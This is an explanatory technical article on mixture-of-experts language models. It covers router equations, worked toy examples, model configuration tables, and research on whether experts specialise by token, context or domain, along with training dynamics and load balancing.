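# Expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models: specialisation and behaviour across domains

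## How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only some of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to process each word, whereas an ordinary, or "dense", model uses all of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, most or all layers contain a set of parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router. The router scores the experts for each word and sends the word through the few with the highest scores. Many of the largest open models use this design.

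Although the name suggests it, nothing in the design of a mixture-of-experts layer requires each expert to handle a particular subject or language, such as law, mathematics or French. Researchers disagree about how much of this division training produces. If different kinds of text run through different parts of a model, the model might perform better on some kinds than on others, behave differently across them, or answer less consistently. Judging whether this happens takes some knowledge of what the router reads, what it selects from and how often it selects.

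### From token to feed-forward layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. It initially depends only on the token, but the layers add context, so the hidden state for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

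Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, does two things in turn. Attention lets a token's hidden state take in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then works on each hidden state separately, with the same weights at every position. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the two steps in a form that simplifies to this:

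u = h + Attention(h)

h′ = u + FFN(u)

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer, u is the hidden state after attention, and h′ goes on to the next layer. (Both lines leave out a rescaling step.) The plus signs mean that each step adds an update to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. The result is a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to and every later layer reads from. An expert can affect the rest of the model only through what it adds to that sum.

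Some recent models depart from the single residual stream found in the smaller models that most routing research studies. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash carries four residual streams in parallel. Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, selectively retrieves the results of earlier layers instead of summing them evenly as older designs do, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which relies on Moonshot's own description.

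What does the feed-forward network compute? *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the textbook form:

FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

The matrix W₁ turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, one for each "neuron". ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original width. Each neuron can be thought of as a pattern to match, paired with a vector to add to the output when the pattern matches. Most current models use a variant with three matrices, in which one set of numbers scales another. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this variant for the experts it studies. Neurons in this variant can still be thought of in the same way.

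### Scores, selection and the weighted sum

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention alone and puts N feed-forward networks where the dense model had one. These are the experts. In Mixtral N is 8, and each expert is a feed-forward block of the standard kind. The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score per expert:

s = W · u

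Top-k routing keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. A softmax then turns the surviving scores into positive weights that sum to one. Writing S for the set of selected experts:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with i and j both in S

h′ = u + Σᵢ gᵢ · Eᵢ(u), with i in S

Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) gives this rule for Mixtral, with k = 2. Experts outside S have weight zero, so the model never runs them.

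Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the layer has four experts, A to D, whose rows in the router are (0, −2), (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products of these rows with a token's hidden state of (0.5, −1.0) give scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. With k = 2, the router selects A and B. The exponentials of their scores are about 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If A's output for this token is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 2), the weighted sum is about (0.73, 0.54). Adding this to the original hidden state gives the hidden state that leaves the layer, about (1.23, −0.46). C and D contribute nothing, although C's score was only 0.5 below B's.

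Suppose the next token has hidden state (1.0, 0.5). The same router gives it scores of −1.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and sends it to B and C.

Models differ in whether they apply the softmax before or after selecting experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, like Mixtral, select first and apply the softmax only to the selected scores (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model from the Allen Institute for AI and Contextual AI, takes the softmax over all 64 experts and keeps the top eight weights without rescaling them (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024). In the toy case, that order would give A and B weights of 0.61 and 0.22, and the remaining 0.17 would go unused. The ratio between A and B stays the same, but their total now depends on how far the selected experts' scores stand out from the others. When all the scores are close together,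 the selected weights are small and the experts as a group add less to the residual stream. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (Mu and Lin, 2025) treats the order as a free design choice, with selection first requiring less computation.

### A fresh selection for every token and layer

Experts are selected separately for each token at each layer. Each layer has its own router and its own set of experts, so expert 5 in layer 10 has no special relation to expert 5 in layer 11. *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching* (2026) counts 1,024 separate experts across all layers of OLMoE and 6,144 across those of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. A 1,000-token document that passes through the Qwen model's 48 layers, with eight experts selected per token at each layer, produces 384,000 selections. No single expert handles the whole document, so one can only ask whether some experts are selected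 more often for it than for other documents.

A token's "route" is the set of experts it gets, either at one layer or across all layers. Even small models have many possible routes. Choosing 2 experts from 8 allows 28 sets at one layer, and choosing 8 from 128 allows about 1.43 trillion. Dai and colleagues used this arithmetic as part of their case for fine-grained experts, meaning many small experts in place of a few big ones. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 sets. Splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from the resulting 64 allows about 4.4 billion, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. These counts are upper limits, and a trained router may use only a small fraction of the possible sets. Still, asking which expert handles a token is often too coarse for current models, because the token's treatment depends on a combination of experts, and two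 tokens can share seven experts out of eight.

Some routers use a preset rule instead of learning which experts to choose. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first several layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models use a fixed hash function to assign experts based only on the token's identity. In these layers, the same token therefore goes to the same experts regardless of context or subject.

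### Where the design came from and why developers adopted it

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They wanted to divide a task among several small networks, which they trained together with a gating network that weighted them. The training rule favoured whichever network did best on a given case, so the networks came to specialise in different cases. The researchers showed this on a task of telling vowels apart.

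The version in today's language models descends from a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. Their purpose, unlike that of earlier work, was to add experts without adding much computation. Earlier systems generally ran every expert on every input and used the gate only to weight the results, whereas Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts with the highest scores. Google's GShard, a 2020 translation model, scaled the method to 600 billion parameters (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*).

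Since then, developers have adopted mixture-of-experts models to save computation. Jiang and colleagues explain that raising N while holding k fixed increases the parameter count but keeps the computation per token effectively constant. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them on each token. In its developers' tests, it matched or beat the dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks with about a fifth of the active parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts models trained about twice as fast as dense models with equal active parameters. Running Mixtral still requires loading all 47 billion parameters into memory, whichever ones a token uses, and routing adds some overhead.

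Mixtral 8x7B is a single language model with eight alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer, not eight complete models. Attention and the vocabulary tables are not duplicated, so the model has 47 billion parameters rather than the 56 billion its name suggests.

Feed-forward blocks are the natural part to copy because they use so much of a transformer's resources. Mu and Lin add that replacing attention would disturb a transformer's core mechanism, although some researchers have also built mixtures of attention heads. In gpt-oss-20b, the feed-forward experts contain 19.1 billion of the 20.9 billion parameters.

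Dai and colleagues wanted experts to specialise so that they would not waste parameters by learning the same things. Mixture-of-experts layers were not designed to make models easier to understand, so if experts turn out to be readable by subject, that is a by-product. Training also discourages uneven use of the experts, through methods called load balancing.

### Shared experts, and the models in use

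Dai and colleagues also set aside one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's selection, and many later models copied this change. The shared experts were meant to hold what is common to all text, so that the routed experts, which the router selects among, could specialise in narrower material. The layer formula adds the outputs of the shared experts to the sum without a router weight.

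The evidence on whether shared experts help is mixed. In many training experiments reported in Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), models without a shared expert tended to do worse than models with one, while a second or third made little difference. Muennighoff and colleagues tested shared experts for OLMoE and judged them ineffective. Both findings may be right for their own models, which differ about tenfold in active parameters and in many other ways. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists the removal of shared experts as a deliberate change from the previous generation, but Qwen3.5 has one again, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). A survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (August 2026), concludes that fine-grained experts do not need a shared one.

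Whether a model has shared experts affects how its routing should be interpreted. A model without them must handle general-purpose processing in its attention layers or its routed experts. Some routed experts may therefore be active on every kind of text simply because all of it contains commas and verb endings.

The table covers five models that researchers often study and, for scale, one of the largest open models of 2026. The counts come from the developers' reports where full reports exist. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they come from *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025). *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives the same expert counts and adds that the model's first layer is dense. For Kimi K3, the expert counts come from SemiAnalysis and the active parameter count comes from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other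 figures.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token (k) | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active | Possible sets per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | none | 47B / 13B | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9B / 1.3B | 4.4 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7B / 2.4B | 75 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none | about 30B / 3B | 1.43 trillion |
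| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none | 20.9B / 3.6B | 35,960 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8T / 104B | about 7 × 10³³ |

Routing sparsity, the fraction of a layer's experts that is active for a token, runs from a quarter in Mixtral to under 2% of the routed experts in Kimi K3. The fraction of parameters that is active is usually higher, because attention runs for every token. *What Broke & Why* warns against confusing the two, since Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 6.25% of its experts but roughly 10% of its parameters. Newer generations of models tend to have more experts and a smaller active share of both experts and parameters.

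The table also shows that the research models are much smaller than the largest models. Kimi K3 has about sixty times as many parameters as Mixtral, and a finding about Mixtral's eight experts may not hold for Kimi K3's 896.

The public knows much less about closed models. In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues named Google's Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts model and GPT-4 as "reportedly" one. Longer lists may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include Claude 3.5 Sonnet without citing a source. Even a full description of a closed model's architecture would reveal little about how its experts specialise, because researchers need access to the running model's internals to record which experts the router selects. Outside researchers generally have that access only when a developer has published the weights, so almost all the evidence on routing is about open models.

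### Tools for reading what a vector contains

Knowing which experts processed a token is not enough to tell what they did with it. Three ideas from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, help with this.

A neural network can represent many more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is inside a quotation" or "this is a chemical name". Each feature is a pattern spread over several neurons, which works because few features are present at once. As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. The same may be true of an expert, since it is made of neurons. An expert that receives both legal citations and Python imports may not be responding to anything they have in common.

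Sparse autoencoders are a way to separate such mixtures. A researcher trains a second network to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and many features match a single concept that a person can describe after looking at the texts that activate them. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) applies the method to layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2²⁰ (just over a million) directions per layer. Each layer has only 128 experts, which suggests that the unit of meaning might be much finer than an expert. The descriptions still need checking, because one that fits the texts that activate a feature most strongly may not fit those that activate it weakly.

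The logit lens shows which tokens a vector promotes. A language model converts its final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine its prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from inside the model. Because experts write to the residual stream, it can be applied to a single expert's output to list the tokens that output makes more likely. This interpretation is direct for the last few layers but less reliable for earlier ones, because later layers transform the expert's output and may use a vector that promotes no sensible token.

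## What the router responds to

The usual router only multiplies a token's hidden state by a matrix, so the subject of a document can affect a route only by changing that hidden state. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues from this that experts specialise because of how a model arranges its hidden states, not because of the routing mechanism. The mathematics is simple and sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the word "myth" suggests.

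### Similar hidden states get similar scores

The four-expert router from the previous section gives the hidden state (0.5, −1.0) scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and selects experts A and B. It gives a nearby hidden state, (0.6, −0.9), scores of 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and −0.9 and again selects A and B. However, hidden states that go to the same experts need not be close together. The distant hidden state (3, −4) gets scores of 8, 6, 3 and −4 and also goes to A and B.

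Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues limits how far apart the scores of two tokens can be. Let u₁ and u₂ be the tokens' hidden states and W the router's matrix. Across a large sample of tokens, a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) finds the r directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along those main directions, so that I − Π keeps the rest. Then:

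‖Wu₁ − Wu₂‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(u₁ − u₂)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(u₁ − u₂)‖

The left side is the distance between the two lists of scores. On the right, ‖WΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector in the main directions, and ‖Π(u₁ − u₂)‖ is the distance between the hidden states along those directions. The last term covers all the other directions. The result follows from splitting u₁ − u₂ into a part along the main directions and a remainder, applying the router to each, and using the triangle inequality. When the hidden states differ mainly along the main directions, the last term is small, and tokens that are close along those directions must get close scores.

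Wang and colleagues took 16 passages of web text and, at the middle layer of five models, compared the distance between hidden states with the distance between router scores for every pair of tokens. Pairs with close hidden states had close scores, but so did some pairs with distant hidden states. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but this result supports only "sufficient".

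Even that is strictly true only of the scores, not of which experts are selected. In the toy router, the hidden state (0.5, −0.26) goes to B and A, while (0.5, −0.24) goes to B and C, because A and C are almost tied. Something similar happens in real models. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert at the tenth layer usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Yet in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the directions outside the largest 1,200 contribute almost nothing to the distance between hidden states. Differences too small to matter for the bound can therefore still change which expert takes one of the last places.

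### Token identity and context

Hidden states reflect both the token and its context, and routing could depend on either. If it depends on the token, an expert that seems to handle mathematics may only be handling equals signs. An equals sign can go to one expert in a proof and another in a program if routing depends on context.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, trained a family of open models and found that routing depended on the token itself. The model they analysed most closely has 32 experts per mixture-of-experts layer and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended, and so did "an", whether it stood before "apple" or began "another". Similar tokens also went to the same expert. "Have", "has" and "had" were among the most common tokens at one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" at another. A third expert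 received much of the mathematics and code, which Xue and colleagues attributed to the router sending it tokens such as the equals sign and the line break, rather than to technical specialisation.

They called the pattern context-independent specialisation. They also compared versions of the model saved at different points in training and found that the preferences formed early and barely changed afterwards, even when they cut the share of code in the training data and changed the training task. They guessed that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending the token to another expert makes the model's predictions worse, so training keeps sending it to the same one.

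Evidence about grammar is harder to interpret. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and trained a small classifier to predict each token's part of speech using only the experts chosen for it at each layer. The classifier was right for 75% to 89% of tokens, depending on the model, so routes carry a good deal of grammatical information. But a router that responded only to token identity could produce the whole result, because guessing the most common part of speech for each word form, without looking at the context, is right 91% of the time. In three of the models, the classifier also lost more accuracy without the early layers than without the late ones, as one would expect if token identity matters most early on.

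Wang and colleagues held the token fixed and changed the context. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" in everyday text and "apple" in code shared many experts at the first layer and fewer at later layers. They found much the same pattern for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. One word and one sentence are too few to measure the effect, but broader tests suggest the same pattern.

*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compared routes while a model wrote code. At the first layer, occurrences of the same token had a route similarity of 0.83, against about 0.09 for different tokens. In the middle layers, similarity fell for the same token and rose for different tokens, probably because attention had by then added context to the hidden states. Much of the variation came from line breaks, spaces and comments, so the figures may differ for ordinary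 prose.

Differences in vocabulary also explain little of the difference between domains, according to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026). For each of 18 groups of text, the study selects the highest-ranking 6.25% of neurons inside the experts. Texts from the same domain share far more of these neurons than texts from different domains. When the comparison was restricted to tokens that occur in all 18 groups, 74% to 91% of that gap remained. The study measures neurons rather than routing, but this result would be hard to explain if the layers responded mostly to token identity.

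Domain differences also tend to grow with depth. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, finds almost no specialisation by domain in the first layers. In DeepSeek-R1, different domains begin with nearly the same mix of experts and separate layer by layer. Medical text in a large Qwen3 model is an exception, using distinct experts from the first layer. An unusual vocabulary could produce that split without contextual information.

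Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's routing seemed to ignore context because the model was undertrained. They did not test this conjecture, and some of the evidence fits it poorly. OpenMoE's routes settled early and did not become less fixed with further training. Xue and colleagues also found the same pattern in an early DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model, though not in Mixtral. Xue and colleagues guess that Mixtral differs because its developers probably built it from a trained dense model, whose hidden states already held plenty of context when the router began to learn.

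The two groups may also disagree less than it seems. Xue and colleagues averaged over many contexts and found that tokens have favourite experts, while Wang and colleagues compared particular contexts and found that some of the experts change. A token can have favourite experts on average and still be sent to some different ones when its context changes.

### Tracing a score to earlier layers

The residual stream is a sum, and the router is linear, so each expert's score is a sum as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this to divide a score among the components that have written to the stream. For an expert whose row in the router is w:

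s = w · x + Σ w · a + Σ w · m

Here x is the token's initial vector, each a is the output of an attention layer up to that point, and each m is the output of an earlier mixture-of-experts layer. Models rescale the hidden state before routing, so Li and colleagues apply the same scale factor to every component, which keeps their sum equal to the rescaled state. They can divide the sum further, down to individual experts or attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer).

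An earlier layer can contribute a lot to the experts' scores without affecting the route. If it adds 5 to every expert's score, the ranking stays the same, but if it adds 3 to one score and subtracts 1 from another, the ranking may change. Li and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how much its contributions vary across experts.

The method was applied to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using 32-token passages. In OLMoE, the token's initial vector strongly influenced routing in the first two layers, but this influence then fell quickly. After the first few layers, earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influenced routing more than attention did. The experts selected at one layer therefore help determine which experts the model selects in later layers.

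A few experts have an outsized effect on routing in later layers. In OLMoE, Li and colleagues removed each layer-1 expert's contribution to the scores at layers 5, 10 and 15 (counting from 0). Removing expert 9's contribution changed the ranking of the top experts far more than removing any other's. Expert 9 also helps to activate an influential expert in layer 4, and the two strongly affect the layers after that only when both are active.

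The decomposition also shows that context affects routing. For example, a model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the right name forward, and these heads influenced routing in the last layer more than heads with no clear role in the task.

A token's initial vector contains no context, but its contributions to the router's scores already cluster by part of speech. At least some of the part-of-speech pattern that Antoine and colleagues found therefore does not depend on context.

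The method attributes each contribution to the component that wrote it, which can understate the role of token identity. If an early layer selects an expert because of the token, and that expert writes information about the token to the residual stream, the method attributes any later effect to the expert. The short passages also gave the models little context.

### The part of the hidden state that controls routing

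A router with N experts can respond to at most N directions in the hidden state. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so at least 1,920 directions have no effect on which experts a given layer selects. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, divide each hidden state accordingly:

u = u_visible + u_blind, where W · u_blind = 0

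A router with two experts might have a weight matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For this router, the hidden state (4, 2, 7) has a visible part, (4, 2, 0), and a blind part, (0, 0, 7). Changing the 7 does not change the scores, but it can change the selected experts' outputs because they process the whole vector.

Ye and colleagues applied this split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the top-ranked expert from each part. The visible part predicts the top expert at its own layer about 99% of the time, because it determines the scores. It predicts the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time, compared with roughly 65% to 75% for the blind part. The information that controls routing therefore changes from one layer to the next. Ye and colleagues attribute this change to the experts, which turn information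 in the blind part into a form that the next router can use. Some of that information may need no processing, because the next router has a different matrix and responds to different directions.

The routing signal also seems to be concentrated in a few large values. In OLMoE, a probe given only the 40 positions with the largest average values correctly predicted the top expert out of 64 about half the time. Probes given 40 random positions were right only 2% or 3% of the time.

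Information about language, token identity and position in the text lies mostly in the part of the hidden state that the router does not respond to, especially in the middle layers. This fits with Li and colleagues' finding that the direct influence of the token's initial vector declines quickly. It may also explain why researchers often find only weak links between single experts and these properties.

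If each layer's router responds to something different, a token's sequence of experts may be more informative than any single expert. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert for each token at nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens with identical sequences, or paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings. Another contained words for substances such as sugar, cholesterol and fat in English, Chinese and Spanish. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports similar groups, such as personal names, punctuation and verbs of speech, in models with both ordinary routing and the modified routing it proposes.

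Ye and colleagues conclude that paths are "monosemantic" (each has a single meaning), while individual experts are "polysemantic" (each responds to several unrelated things). The number of possible paths explains part of this result. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, and the sample contained about 10 million tokens, so tokens with exactly the same path were bound to be alike in some way. The number of paths alone does not explain why those tokens are alike in meaning across languages.

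To find the source of this, Ye and colleagues clustered tokens by each part of the hidden state separately. Samples of ten tokens from a cluster contained 4.3 different tokens on average for the visible part, but only 1.1 for the blind part, where most samples repeated a single token. They take this as evidence that the visible part represents what a token does in its context. But the visible part is far smaller, with at most 32 of 2,880 directions in gpt-oss-20b, and any part that small might fail to distinguish exact tokens and so group them more loosely. Ye and colleagues report no comparison with random parts of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the result reflects what the router has learned. The same doubt applies to their finding about language, token identity and position.

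### Whether specialisation is a myth

If hidden states determine routes, explaining a route means explaining what the hidden state represents at that layer and how it came to represent it. Knowing the router's weights is not enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that expert specialisation is at least as hard to understand as hidden states, which researchers do not fully understand in dense models either. This seems right, but it does not mean that experts don't specialise.

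Proposition 1 holds for any linear router, including one with random weights, so it cannot show whether a trained router divides tokens usefully. Other evidence suggests that the division is not arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found that trained routers align with the main directions of ordinary text, and that shuffling or reversing the tokens made the routers' scores less decisive. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared tokens' actual routes with alternative routes of the same size, matched for how heavily the model uses the experts. The actual routes fitted their tokens better in all 18 comparisons, and the alternatives left errors 1% to 90% larger, with a median of 28%. The experts still overlapped considerably, so each was better suited to some tokens but was not the only expert suited to them.

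Hidden states explain why a trained model sends a token to particular experts, but routing helps to shape those hidden states, so it must be part of the cause of specialisation too. By the tenth layer, a hidden state already contains the outputs of the experts that earlier routers selected, and these outputs usually influence the next selection most. Training adjusts the routers, the experts and the hidden states together. Wang and colleagues themselves prove, for a simplified case, that load balancing pushes a router to ignore directions that all tokens share.

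Cases where routing fails to match human categories give stronger support to the "myth". Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used on them. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts, as did solutions to different problems by the same writer, so the writer appeared to affect routing roughly as much as the problem did. Wang and colleagues also found that the experts a model uses on a prompt do not reliably predict the experts it uses while answering.

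These results are evidence against treating a route as a label for a particular problem, but they reveal little about broad domains because every solution compared was mathematical. Wang and colleagues compared 100 passages of web text with 100 passages of mathematics. Pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and less similar passages tended to use less similar experts. They accept the domain specialisation that others have reported and offer this pattern as its explanation.

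An expert can also be selective without specialising in a subject. *RouterInterp* (2026), a method for describing experts in words, allows for this by giving an expert a separate description for each pattern that activates it. A pattern can be as narrow as an opening bracket directly after a function name in Python code.

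## How training divides the work among experts

Experts normally come to differ during training, without developers assigning them subjects. The experts and routers of a new model usually start with random weights, and training adjusts them together to improve next-token prediction. Each expert improves on the tokens it receives, which makes the router more likely to send it similar ones. This feedback loop makes the experts differ, but it can also leave a layer with a few overused experts and many useless ones. Developers therefore add load balancing, which prevents this but can also keep experts from specialising.

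### How small differences grow

Training repeatedly measures the model's prediction error, called the loss, and computes how a small change in each parameter would affect it. These effects make up the gradient. Training then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

A router starts with random weights, so it scores some experts above others for a given token even before training. It sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores, so only they receive a gradient from it and improve on similar tokens. The router also receives a gradient, which raises the scores of the selected experts that helped most. Similar tokens then become more likely to go to those experts, and the cycle repeats. *Robust Experts* (2025), which studies image networks, describes the same loop and adds that some experts may receive no gradient if their initial scores are too low for every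 input.

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write the loop as equations for a simplified layer that mixes all its experts instead of selecting a few. Let pᵢ be the router's weight for expert i, sᵢ its score, Eᵢ its output, and R the layer's error, meaning its output minus the correct output. With a squared-error loss, each training step makes changes proportional to these:

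change in Eᵢ = −pᵢ · R

change in sᵢ = −pᵢ · (Eᵢ · R − Σⱼ pⱼ Eⱼ · R)

The first line means that an expert with a weight of 0.7 gets seven times the correction of an expert with a weight of 0.1. The second means that an expert's score rises when its output counters the error better than the weighted average does. Suppose the correct output is 1 and two equally weighted experts output 0.2 and 0. The layer outputs 0.1, so R is −0.9. Both experts get the same correction, but the first expert's score rises by 0.045 and the second's falls by the same amount. The first expert therefore has more weight at the next step and gets the larger correction.

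The loop produces specialisation when different experts lead on different tokens. If expert A starts slightly ahead on code and expert B on poetry, both leads grow. But if A starts ahead on nearly all tokens, the router sends it nearly all of them, and the layer collapses onto one expert. As Xu and colleagues point out, each input can depend on very few experts while the layer's overall load stays even, so a strong preference for certain experts on one token is not a sign of collapse.

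Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces collapse to a single equation. His model has two experts and no inputs. Whenever the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount set by a, the strength of the feedback. Scores also decay at a rate γ, and a temperature T sets how weakly the router responds to score differences. The gap y between the two scores then follows:

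dy/dt = a · tanh(y / 2T) − γ · y

An even split is stable only if the feedback strength a is at most 2γT. When γ and T both equal 1, any early lead dies away at a feedback strength of 1.5. At a strength of 3, even the smallest lead grows until one expert takes about 93% of the tokens.

Kiselev also trained two simple experts on a curve with one shape for negative inputs and another for positive ones. When the router had little built-in bias towards either expert, each expert specialised in about half of the curve. With a strong bias, the router collapsed to sending everything to one expert, and the error rose.

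Collapse can also be slow to reverse. In the simplest two-expert case that Xu and colleagues analyse, a neglected expert with a steady advantage over its rival recovers in a time inversely proportional to its starting probability, so an expert at 0.1% takes about ten times as long as one at 1%. Recovery is slow because a low probability shrinks both the gradient on the expert's score and the effect of any change in that score. Top-k routing also makes recovery harder, because an expert outside the top k does not learn from the token.

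### What theory can prove

Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure in Gradient-Based Learning*, prove that under certain conditions this loop can find real hidden groups in data rather than only amplify accidents. They study inputs that come from several unlabelled clusters. The correct output for each cluster combines a function of its own with a function that all clusters share, but the shared function's contributions cancel out over the whole data set. In some cases the proof covers, a single network never learns the shared function, because the clusters pull its weights in opposite directions. A mixture of experts can separate the clusters and learn both kinds of function.

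The proof turns on how fast small advantages grow. Let a be the alignment between a neuron in an expert and the direction that matters for one cluster. Early in training, it grows roughly as:

da/dt = a^(k−1)

The number k, which must be greater than 2, measures how hard the function is to learn. If k is 4 and two neurons start at alignments of 0.02 and 0.01, the second has only reached about 0.0115 by the time the first gets close to 1. The first neuron's lead has grown from twofold to almost ninetyfold. The router can then learn which expert suits which cluster, because the experts now differ enough to affect its gradient.

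The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each cluster must follow a bell-shaped distribution around its own centre, and there must be somewhat more experts than clusters so that at least one expert starts with an advantage on each cluster. Kawata and colleagues also train the experts and the router in separate stages and restart the experts from random weights partway through. They then send each input to every expert whose score passes a threshold, instead of to a fixed number of experts.

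Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, drop the separate stages and train the router and experts together, but in their model every expert processes every input. They train one mixture of experts to imitate a second one with fixed weights. The first model recovers the second's experts one after another, and its surplus experts stay unused. In a simulation where a model with 25 experts imitated one with 5, exactly one of the 25 matched each of the 5.

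Neither proof covers the usual case in language models, where a router selects a fixed number of experts and trains alongside them with load balancing. Both assume that the data or the target divides cleanly into hidden parts. They make it plausible that experts in a language model learn real structure, but give no reason to expect that structure to match human categories such as law or chemistry.

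### The balancing loss

The usual defence against collapse is to add a second term to the loss. For a layer with N experts, it is:

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the batch. If there are four experts and both quantities are 0.25 for each, L = 4 × (4 × 0.0625) = 1.0. If both quantities are 0.7 for one expert and 0.1 for each of the others, L = 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a small multiple of L. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) multiply L by 0.008 in one set of experiments in *Demons in the Detail*.

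The token shares are calculated from counts, which do not change smoothly, so the gradient acts through the probabilities. Raising an expert's average probability increases L at a rate of N · fᵢ, which is 2.8 for the busy expert in the example and 0.4 for each of the others. Training therefore shifts probability away from the busy expert. Every expert has a probability, so this shift can raise the score of an expert that receives no tokens.

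Developers balance the load across experts for two reasons, and *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has confused them. The first is to keep every expert trained, which only requires that each gets enough tokens over the whole of training. The second is speed. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and if one expert is overloaded, the other chips wait for it. Keeping all the chips busy is a much stricter requirement, because the loads must be nearly equal in every small batch.

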